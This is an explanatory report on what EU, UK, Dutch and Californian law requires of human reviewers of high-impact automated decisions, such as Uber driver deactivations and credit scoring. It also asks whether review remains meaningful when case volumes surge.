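# Human oversight of high-impact AI decisions: what different laws require and whether reviewers can do it when volumes surge

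## What human oversight of an automated decision is

Human oversight of an automated decision is the work of monitoring a system that makes or prepares decisions about people, understanding its output, and overriding or stopping it. Lenders, employers, benefit offices and online platforms use such systems to refuse loans, screen job applicants, set payments and close accounts. Most laws on oversight concern high-impact systems, which are AI systems that organisations use for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or livelihood.

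*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the legal idea of human oversight to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision on automated processing alone if the decision involved an assessment of human behaviour. A European directive of 1995 extended the rule beyond the courts. Since May 2018, the rule has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Newer laws have given people other tasks, and "oversight" now covers jobs that have little in common except that a person is involved.

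A system's provider is the organisation that develops and supplies it. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a bank or city council. The reviewer is the person the deployer assigns to check, confirm, change or overrule the system's output in individual cases.

### From data to action

In most automated decision-making (ADM) about people, the deployer collects data, a model turns the data into a score, and a threshold turns the score into an action. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example in its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (March 2026). An insurer's system analyses drivers' social media posts for words, phrases and sentiment, and classes each driver as "safe" or "unsafe". It then converts the class into a risk score, and the insurer bases the premium on the score.

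The step that produces the score is profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local councils, places profiling after the processing of personal data and before decision-making. Profiling and decision-making can overlap, however. According to Rijo, the EU's highest court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be the decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

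The threshold usually gets too little attention. Somebody chooses it in advance, and the deployer can double or halve the number of people the system acts against by moving it, without changing the data or the model.

Not every automatic output is a decision about a person. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a shop that accepts only certain payment cards, where the till merely applies a decision the shop has already made. The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform that weighs a person's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour, then allows or blocks the lease. The platform evaluates the person, and the outcome depends on that evaluation. Whether the software counts as AI matters less. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, also covers rule-based systems in its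 *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025).

### Where a person can enter

In review before effect, a person checks a case before the decision affects anyone. Engineers describe this reviewer as "in the loop" because the process cannot finish a case until the reviewer acts.

A person can also be "on the loop", monitoring error rates, odd patterns and individual outputs while the system acts on its own, with the power to step in or switch it off. When volumes rise, cases pile up in front of a reviewer who is in the loop, but a system with someone on the loop keeps acting at full speed even if that person falls behind.

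In review on request, the remaining type of oversight, a reviewer looks at the case again after the person concerned challenges the decision.

People also shape a system before launch, when they choose its data, model and threshold. The ICO does not count that work as involvement in a decision, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. The EDPS considers real-time supervision the most consequential stage, because an operator can still intervene before the output takes effect. It also concedes that checking every decision in real time is often impractical where volumes are high, as in welfare or policing, and that deployers may have people examine a sample instead. It objects to sampling because the check comes after the decision has taken effect, and because errors in cases outside the sample may never be found.

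### The four legal roles

Laws turn these points of entry into four different roles for a person.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The restriction doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. The UK statute treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", which means participation by someone who considers the case and has the competence and authority to change the outcome. This rule doesn't require organisations to involve a person. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which deals with recruitment, employers can either involve a person consistently and fall outside the rules, or automate fully and apply the legal safeguards.

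Some laws impose a duty to oversee an AI system as a whole. The EU's AI Act, the best-known example, places this duty on providers and deployers of certain systems. Human oversight in this sense means that people monitor the system, understand its output, and can override or stop it. An organisation may be able to meet the duty without having anyone read every file.

**A decision reserved to a person.** Here the law requires a person to make a certain type of decision, whatever the system recommends. This role matters in platform work. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states are still writing into national law, explicitly limits automated deactivation of workers' accounts, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026).

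**Review on request** is a person's right to have someone look again at a decision about them, with a real possibility of a different result. The ICO calls this "human intervention" and warns organisations not to confuse it with "human involvement". According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), intervention applies after a solely automated significant decision and begins when the person asks for it. Spot checks do not count as intervention because the person affected does not request them.

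Data protection law includes two of these roles. According to Shoosmiths, human review in the UK determines whether a decision is solely automated, and is also a compliance task in its own right. The same employee could do both jobs, but one cannot replace the other. Even a good appeals process does not make the original decision any less automated.

The dispute over Uber's driver accounts partly concerns the difference between human involvement in a decision and human review on request. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic deactivations, including temporary ones on suspicion of fraud, in which it found a complete absence of human intervention, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority, which cooperated on the case. Uber has said that it will appeal the fine and that its policies include human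 reviews, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. According to IO+, the company also says that a human always takes part in permanent deactivations and that drivers can appeal deactivations. The first of these claims concerns involvement, but an appeal is review on request and would not by itself answer a finding that nobody took part in the original decision.

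The UK material is still unsettled. The ICO's consultation on its draft closed on 29 May 2026, and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions should not take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, as DCMS announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

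### "Meaningful" and "effective"

Regulators describe oversight that works as "meaningful" or "effective", often using the words as synonyms. In September 2025, the EDPS gave each a working definition, but stressed that these were not legal interpretations. Oversight is meaningful when a person is actively involved in a way that improves the quality of the system's decisions, and has the power and position to monitor the system in substance. A procedural formality or symbolic gesture does not qualify. Oversight is effective when the person's involvement has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", by which the EDPS means less harm, more fairness, and better, more reliable decisions that are easier to account for.

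Roughly, "meaningful" describes the person's part in the process and "effective" describes the result. A reviewer can open every file, weigh the evidence and have full authority to reverse the system's decisions, yet still miss most of its errors. An auditor could confirm the reviewer's diligence from logs, job descriptions and training records, but finding the missed errors requires knowing which decisions were wrong, and that usually takes a test.

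In the EDPS wording, "meaningful" and "effective" oversight overlap. Its "meaningful" already includes an improvement in quality, so the diligent reviewer who catches nothing provides neither. The UK phrase "meaningful human involvement" does not require such an improvement. The ICO looks at whether the reviewer has the authority, training and information to change the outcome, and whether the review comes early enough to do so. An organisation might satisfy that test without having effective oversight in the EDPS's sense.

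The EDPS takes its four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The operator needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real aim of reducing risk to the people affected. The EDPS treats time separately, as something the organisation must provide, and adds that the amount needed depends on the task. For example, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than judging whether it shows an offence.

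The conditions for oversight failed together in Poland's public employment service. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use it, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS concludes that the advisers were unable in practice to oversee the system.

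Besides facing pressure from managers, reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. The EDPS argues that if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process has in effect become automated.

### "High-risk", "high-impact", "consequential", "significant"

Laws use different terms for what is serious enough to regulate. The EU AI Act uses "high-risk", while South Korea's AI Basic Act and US federal policy use "high-impact". Both terms describe a system or a use of one. "Consequential", from US state legislation, and "significant", used in the UK and California, describe the decision.

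The labels overlap heavily, since a system is usually high-risk or high-impact because of the decisions it is used for, but they are not interchangeable. Under a White House budget office memorandum quoted in Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025), AI in US federal agencies is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system that only advises an official can meet that definition. In the UK, the rules on automated decisions apply only if the decision is both significant and solely automated. The ICO accepts that freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud can be significant because of its effect on the person's finances.

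### High-volume incidents

A review team's capacity is the number of cases it can review properly in a given time. Deployers plan that capacity around ordinary days. A high-volume incident is a period in which cases needing human review arrive much faster than usual.

An outside event can sharply increase the number of cases, as when a recession sends more people to the benefit office or a criminal group attacks a payment service. The system then correctly detects a real increase in activity. The system can also develop a fault, perhaps after a bad software update or a corrupted data feed, and make many wrong decisions at once. The ICO warns that errors in automated processes, such as out-of-date data, "can scale quickly" and affect large numbers of people.

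Surges caused by outside events and surges caused by system faults call for different responses. After an outside event, each case may need its own judgement, and reviewers' time is the obvious shortage. After a fault, thousands of cases may share one mistake, which engineers can correct at the source far faster than reviewers can correct it file by file. The queue looks much the same in both situations at first, and a real wave of fraud can also cause a system to make new errors. The ICO advises organisations to track how often reviewers change decisions that people have challenged, since regular changes may point to a problem in the system. This evidence is available only after people have complained and reviewers have worked through some of the complaints.

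In a hypothetical example, a delivery platform runs a fraud system that flags workers' accounts for suspension. A worker whose account is suspended cannot take orders or earn. The system flags 1,000 accounts on a normal day, but 12,000 a day during a three-day incident. The platform has 40 reviewers, each with six hours a day for reviews, and a proper review takes 12 minutes.

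## When a person's involvement stops a decision counting as automated

Under data protection law, real involvement by a person takes a decision outside the special rules on automated decisions, but involvement that is only a formality does not. The rest of data protection law applies either way, so a deployer with excellent reviewers still has to keep its data accurate and tell people what it does with the data.

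Deployers therefore have a strong reason to describe their reviewers as decision-makers. Regulators and courts have to work out whether the reviewers actually make decisions.

### Article 22 and token involvement

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Dutch data protection authority treats this as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes the right. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards. Under two of the three exceptions, these explicitly include a chance to contest the decision with a human, as the law firm Mills & Reeve notes in *€825m Fine For Uber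 Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could try to avoid it by paying someone to click "confirm" on every output. Europe's data protection authorities say in joint guidelines that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

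That rules out the employee who just clicks, but it doesn't settle how much consideration is enough. The Dutch authority acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful, and cited two researchers, Lazcoz and de Hert, who had found few court precedents that help define it.

### When the score is already the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which one company ran the scoring system and another made the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and supplies the figure to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only general information, arguing that its customers made the lending decisions.

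The court held in this case, C-634/21, that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract, even when a person at the lender formally takes the last step. The judges were concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The lender would have to give one, but would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

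After this ruling, whether a decision counts as automated depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score, as well as on whether a person handled the case. The court gave no figure for how heavy that reliance has to be. A loan officer who opens every file but refuses nearly everyone below a certain score is probably drawing strongly on it, while one who often departs from the score after looking at income and payment records probably isn't. Many real lending decisions presumably fall between these two cases.

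The reasoning could apply well beyond credit. If the delivery platform buys its fraud scores from an outside provider and the platform's reviewers almost always follow them, the provider may be making automated decisions about the workers, even though it has never suspended anyone itself.

Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to other scoring systems. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the Austrian regulator decided in September 2025 that automatically generated indicators of creditworthiness violated the article. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

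SCHUFA also created a problem for public bodies that use profiles to choose whom to investigate, because a high risk score that sends a tax return to an inspector might already count as a decision. In advice to the Dutch government, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) accepted automated risk selection without a specific law authorising it, provided the deployer has first examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination and reassesses it periodically. According to a letter from the Dutch cabinet to parliament, the main condition is that any consequences for the person may begin only after meaningful human intervention.

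The order of events is therefore decisive, even if the software and reviewers are the same. If a fraud system only selects accounts for a reviewer to examine, the worker can keep earning during the review. If it suspends an account before sending it to a reviewer, the worker has already lost income by the time anyone looks.

### Time and workload in the Dutch guidance

The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, went on to set out in detail what a reviewer needs in a document called *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which it put out for consultation in March 2025. In that document, "intervention" mostly means what the UK statute calls "involvement", a reviewer's part in a decision before it becomes final.

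According to the consultation text, the less time a reviewer has, the less meaningful the intervention is. The text sets no minimum review time. The time needed depends on the context, and may be shorter for a decision with milder consequences. The authority warns that reviewers may not have or take enough time in organisations that stress efficiency, require a certain number of assessments per day or set commercial targets.

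The authority suggests that organisations find out how long reviewers usually spend on an output, how many cases they assess on an average day, and whether they have a daily minimum. To get an estimate, an organisation can go through the process with reviewers several times, using synthetic data if necessary. The authority considers it essential to establish the time needed in a test phase before launch. The organisation could later compare that figure with its actual workload.

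The consultation text quotes research by Wagner (2019) on workers who moderated social media content after an algorithm had flagged it. They typically had a few seconds per item, and worked for low pay in difficult conditions. Wagner concluded that people seemed to be involved partly to "suggest human agency when there is actually very little".

If the delivery platform's 40 reviewers tried to look at all 12,000 accounts flagged on one day of the incident, they would have 72 seconds for each account instead of 12 minutes. Nothing in Article 22 or the Dutch text makes a 72-second review unlawful in itself, but the platform would have to show what a reviewer can find out about a suspected fraudster in that time, and whether it is enough to disagree with the system.

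To disagree with a system, a reviewer often needs facts it does not have. In one of the authority's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment. In another, a misplaced comma produces an amount so large that it looks like fraud, and a person recognises the typing error. Reviewers may need to contact the person concerned to clear up an odd entry. The authority says the decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to consider such information.

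Authority to overrule the system also has to exist in practice. The consultation text describes a manager who receives an automated warning about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has ever shown the manager how to change the record. The text also describes the Polish employment service, where advisers learned from a handbook that the system recorded every change. A trainer warned some of them that they would have to explain their corrections to the ministry, and advisers rarely went against the algorithm.

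The authority suggests that organisations track how often reviewers reject an output, as a starting point for investigating whether they are doing more than agreeing with the system. A low rejection rate is ambiguous, because an accurate system and a passive reviewer both produce one. A better check is to plant misleading data or false outputs among the real cases and see whether reviewers catch them, which the authority calls "mystery shopping". It also recommends giving reviewers some cases to decide without the algorithm, but warns that monitoring can make them less willing to question a system.

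The authority says its guidance is not a checklist. It also acknowledges that people have biases and that their reasoning is not always more transparent than an algorithm's. Companies, public bodies, trade associations and academics responded to the consultation, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of the replies from May 2025. The authority announced the final guidance on 24 July 2025 in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), and the Dutch government's digital policy site, Digital Government, reported its publication in *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The guidance helps organisations apply Article 22, but courts ultimately decide what the article means.

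### Uber's driver accounts

Uber has faced both versions of the question: whether its reviewers did enough, and whether there were any.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that a specialist team had examined the software's fraud signals before the company closed the accounts, and a lower court had accepted this defence in 2021. The Court of Appeal found that Uber had failed to show that the team's involvement was much more than a symbolic act. It therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the decisions.

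The burden was on Uber to show that its team made a difference. A company in that position needs records, made at the time, of what its reviewers looked at and how often they disagreed with the system.

The August 2026 fine of €824.99 million came from a separate case. It began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme took to the French regulator. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The events date from 2018 to 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities.

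The authority examined deactivations for suspected fraud and for low customer ratings. In suspected fraud cases, Uber's systems suspended accounts temporarily. Sterling's examples are drivers who, the software concluded, had taken unnecessary detours to inflate fares or had accepted trips without intending to complete them. Low ratings led to temporary deactivation and, if they stayed low, to permanent removal. The authority found that Uber had made these decisions fully automatically and had not told drivers enough about the automated decision-making, which was a separate breach of Article 13.

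Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", PPC Land reports. Uber has said that its fraud suspensions were usually brief, but a driver earns nothing through the platform while one lasts, and the authority counted temporary deactivations as significant decisions. The word "first" is important because a prompt review afterwards would not have changed that.

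Uber says it has never automated a permanent deactivation, while the authority says software sometimes removed low-rated drivers permanently. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026), the company also told a Dutch news site that it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. That wording suggests it once did, though it may only be a loose description of current policy. An appeal court would have to settle what happened.

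Uber also calls the fine disproportionate. It points out that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one reason for removal in a single year and excludes temporary fraud suspensions, for which the authority has published no total, according to The Next Web. The authority calculated the fine from Uber's turnover. PPC Land puts the fine at about 1.85% of the company's 2025 worldwide turnover of roughly €44.5 billion, against a legal maximum of 4%.

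According to the European Data Protection Board, Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has made a final decision yet. The outcome could take years. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

The 2023 judgment is the more useful precedent for a company that has reviewers. The 2026 fine was based on a finding that no person was involved, so it gives little guidance on how careful a review has to be.

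### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which organisations may take solely automated decisions. According to PPC Land, it would also state that an organisation may use automation alone even where a human could have taken the decision. PPC Land argues that such a rule would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct.

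Under the proposal, a platform could probably argue more easily that automatic suspensions were necessary for its contracts with drivers, and the argument would not fail merely because the platform could have hired reviewers. But a symbolic review would still not count as a real one, and the law would continue to distinguish solely automated decisions from others. An organisation would just have less at stake if its decisions were classed as solely automated.

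PPC Land still described the change as a proposal in August 2026. The current Article 22 applies until the European Parliament and the member states adopt a new one.

### The UK test

The UK has already loosened its rules through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU regulation, with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A has been in force since 5 February 2026. An organisation may now make most kinds of significant decision by automated means alone if it provides safeguards, including human intervention on request. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use special categories of data, such as information about health or religion.

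Token involvement therefore has different consequences in the EU and the UK. In the EU, it can make the decision itself unlawful unless an exception applies. A UK organisation may often have been free to automate the decision, but it had to give people the safeguards, and it probably hasn't done so if it sincerely believed that its reviewers were deciding. Mills & Reeve considers the UK framework more permissive, but cautions that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal there.

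The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* does not define the "meaningful human involvement" on which Article 22A depends, but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far profiling produced the decision. The ICO explains that profiling is often complex, so reviewers may struggle to explain or challenge the result.

Article 22D also lets the Secretary of State make regulations declaring that a specified type of case does, or does not, have meaningful human involvement. Parliament must approve the regulations. A government could use this power to stop organisations from relying on superficial reviews, or to approve a form of review that the ICO would consider inadequate.

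The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would apparently fall outside that definition if an officer could have intervened but never did. The Act applies the "meaningful" test to police and other law enforcement bodies, but lets them withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

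For everyone else, the ICO supplies the detail in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026. It says that a person should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training and expertise to know how the system reaches its results, what they mean, and what its limits and risks are; and
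- weigh the information that the decision rests on.

The list is not exhaustive, and the ICO can still revise the draft wording. Much of it resembles the European guidelines, but the ICO is stricter about coverage because it expects the person to apply the criteria to every decision they make about somebody. Ad hoc spot checks are not sufficient, since the unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. The organisation should also record how the person took part.

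The ICO therefore looks at individual decisions, and one system can produce both solely automated decisions and decisions that are not solely automated. If the delivery platform's reviewers properly examine 1,000 of the 12,000 flagged accounts before suspension and the system suspends the other 11,000 by itself, those 11,000 suspensions are solely automated, even if the platform chose sensibly which accounts to review.

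Even a careful review counts only if it happens before the organisation applies the decision to the person affected, while the reviewer can still change it. The ICO gives an example of meaningful involvement in which a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning. In its contrasting example, an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift, and nobody reviews or adjusts the result. Involvement is also not meaningful when a bank automatically decides on higher credit limits and a person looks only if a customer objects, or when an organisation's staff only type in the data.

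### Red, amber and green candidates

The ICO compared this standard with practice when it examined employers' use of automated recruitment tools. Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported decisions. The tools analysed written applications or skills tests and scored each candidate for "fit". Hiring managers then viewed the scores on a dashboard and selected people for the next stage, so a person nominally made every choice.

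The ICO concluded that employers were in practice using the tools to take solely automated decisions. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when many applications came in. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. Managers focused on the top of the list and either rubber-stamped the results for candidates at the bottom or did not intervene there at all.

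In a case study in the same report, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can also read the candidates' answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores but in practice prioritises the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager had full access to the file and the power to decide otherwise.

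This manager would pass on most formal measures, because the employer has provided training, information and authority. But the manager reads green candidates' answers carefully and rejects red candidates, who have the most to lose, without considering theirs. An auditor who looked only at job descriptions and access rights would not notice.

The manager's behaviour is understandable, because an employer with 20 places and 2,000 applicants buys a scoring tool so that nobody has to read every application. The ICO acknowledges that such tools exist to reduce human labour, but holds that an employer stays outside the rules only if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate. It also expects developers to review the tools' design and marketing.

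Its findings describe a pattern but do not measure how common it is. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. Zinc sells services to recruiters, so it is not an ideal source for that figure, but the survey suggests that some employers no longer claim to review rejected candidates.

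Something similar could happen on the delivery platform even if its software and rules stayed the same. On a normal day, a reviewer reads the delivery history behind each fraud flag. During the incident, the same reviewer might confirm suspensions for the highest fraud scores at a glance, to save time for the doubtful cases. Under the ICO's approach, those suspensions would count as solely automated, and the platform would need safeguards it may not have prepared.

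### California's three conditions

California applies a similar test in its regulations on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), made under the state's consumer privacy law. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use ADMT for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT duties. These include giving notice before use, explaining the technology to people who ask and, with exceptions, letting people opt out. Significant decisions include suspending or terminating employees and independent contractors, so a platform's couriers could be covered under either status.

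A technology is ADMT if it processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. It substantially replaces human decision-making when the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. For a reviewer's work to count as involvement under the regulation, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision, must review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

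These conditions overlap with the ICO's but require less technical knowledge. The ICO expects reviewers to understand the system's logic and limitations, whereas California expects them to know how to interpret and use its output. A fraud reviewer could perhaps do that with a good manual, without knowing how the model works. The second condition is more demanding. A reviewer who sees only a score and a "suspend" button has no other information to analyse, so if the delivery history was relevant, the business cannot claim human involvement.

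An earlier draft of California's regulations also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, for instance by producing a score that a person uses as a key factor. The state's privacy agency dropped that wording in 2025. A reviewer in California can therefore rely heavily on a score without bringing the decision under the ADMT rules, provided the review meets all three conditions. In the EU, the same reliance could bring the decision within Article 22 under the SCHUFA ruling.

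## Oversight duties on those who build and use high-impact systems

A deployer can avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by involving its reviewers meaningfully in each case. Human oversight duties would still apply, because they depend on how the law classes the system. If a system is classed as high-risk or high-impact, people must be able to monitor it and intervene, regardless of how many of its decisions they sign off on.

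The EU's AI Act has the most detailed version of this duty. Article 14 covers how providers build high-risk systems, and Article 26 covers how deployers staff and run them. In July 2026 the EU postponed both articles, so neither applies before 2 December 2027.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's web page *Article 14*, which gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, marks no amendments, so the postponement did not change the article's substance.

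Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Testing them before launch is therefore not enough. The article doesn't define "effectively".

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the deployer uses the system as intended and when someone misuses it in a way the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most where risks persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. The overseer's job is hard, since the errors that better data and engineering fail to remove are probably the ones that are difficult to spot.

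Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A fraud system that suspends workers by itself should therefore have stronger measures than one that only ranks accounts for a reviewer. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. On the delivery platform, the provider might build in a limit that pauses the system when suspensions rise sharply, or specify that the deployer must have a reviewer read the delivery history before any suspension takes effect. Because either type of measure can suffice, a provider may in some cases leave most of the oversight to the deployer's staff.

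Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it, and to detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives information or recommendations to people who decide;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output; and
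- intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar.

These are abilities, and the article doesn't specify how often anyone must use them. The platform could arguably give them all to a small group that watches suspension rates and pauses the system when daily flags jump from 1,000 to 12,000. If a faulty software update caused the jump, this would help workers more than reading any number of files. But it would do little for a worker wrongly flagged during a real wave of fraud, because the totals wouldn't reveal the mistake.

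The item on automation bias is weak, because people can know about a bias and still have it.

The "safe state" is also harder to identify for a fraud system than for a machine. A robot arm that stops moving is usually safe, but if the platform halts its fraud system, workers already suspended may stay locked out. If it restores all their accounts at once, it lets real fraudsters back in. The article leaves the choice between these to the provider and deployer, who have to make it before an incident.

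### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 adds a check for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The Act's recital 73, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person. It also allows the two people to come from one or more organisations and to include the system's operator, so a deployer doesn't need two extra reviewers for each match. Each person must still judge the match separately, and a colleague who merely countersigns the operator's conclusion has presumably not done so.

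The requirement for two people does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception needs a basis in law, so a police force can't decide the matter for itself. However, a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The rest of Article 14 still applies to these systems.

The two-person check on biometric matches is the only requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act that sets how many people must review a decision. The article doesn't specify how long the two should spend on a match or how many matches they may check in a day.

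### What the deployer has to do

Article 26(2) sets out the deployer's main duty, which is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The July amendments did not change this wording, which appears in both the older text in the European Commission's *Article 26* and the amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

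Competence and training concern the overseers themselves, while authority and support depend on their organisation. The Polish job advisers described earlier had formal authority but would probably not have met the requirements for training and support.

Article 26(2) is stricter than the Act's general rule on staff knowledge of AI. Since July 2026, a softened version of the general rule has required providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A deployer of a high-risk system would not meet Article 26(2) if it held a training day for its overseers and learned that they still could not interpret the output.

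Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months in most cases. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk as defined in the Act, even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

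That last duty could matter more than individual review in a high-volume incident. If a bad update causes most of the platform's 12,000 daily flags, the platform may have to switch the system off once it has reason to suspect the fault, however many reviewers it has. A fault is hard to spot early because it looks like a real wave of fraud at first. Overseers who monitor the system properly should be able to tell the two apart sooner, so there is good reason to keep some staff on monitoring even when the queue of individual cases is long.

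### No staffing level, time per case or maximum caseload

Neither article specifies how many people a deployer needs, how long a review should take or how many cases one person may handle. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the oversight measures the provider indicates.

A regulator could still use the open-ended wording to argue that 40 reviewers facing 12,000 flags a day lack the "necessary support", or that nobody can effectively oversee a system that produces flags so much faster than people can review them. The platform would answer that Article 14 is about being able to intervene, and that its staff could stop the system at any moment. That answer is fairly strong if a trained person is watching the system and has permission to stop it, but much weaker if the platform has named individual review as its oversight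 measure and knows that its reviewers can't keep up.

The provider could also set a binding limit on reviewers' workload, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, which can include oversight measures. If a software company's instructions limited each reviewer to 30 fraud flags a day, a deployer that ignored the limit would probably breach Article 26. But a software company has little commercial reason to include such a limit, because it makes the product more expensive to run. A platform that develops its own system is both provider and deployer, so it would be setting the limit for itself.

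There is no settled way for an authority to test any of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on Article 14, describes possible methods ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the platform has appointed and trained its overseers and given them a stop button. An experiment would be needed to find out whether they catch wrongful suspensions, and to show how they perform during an incident, it would have to use the volume of cases an incident produces.

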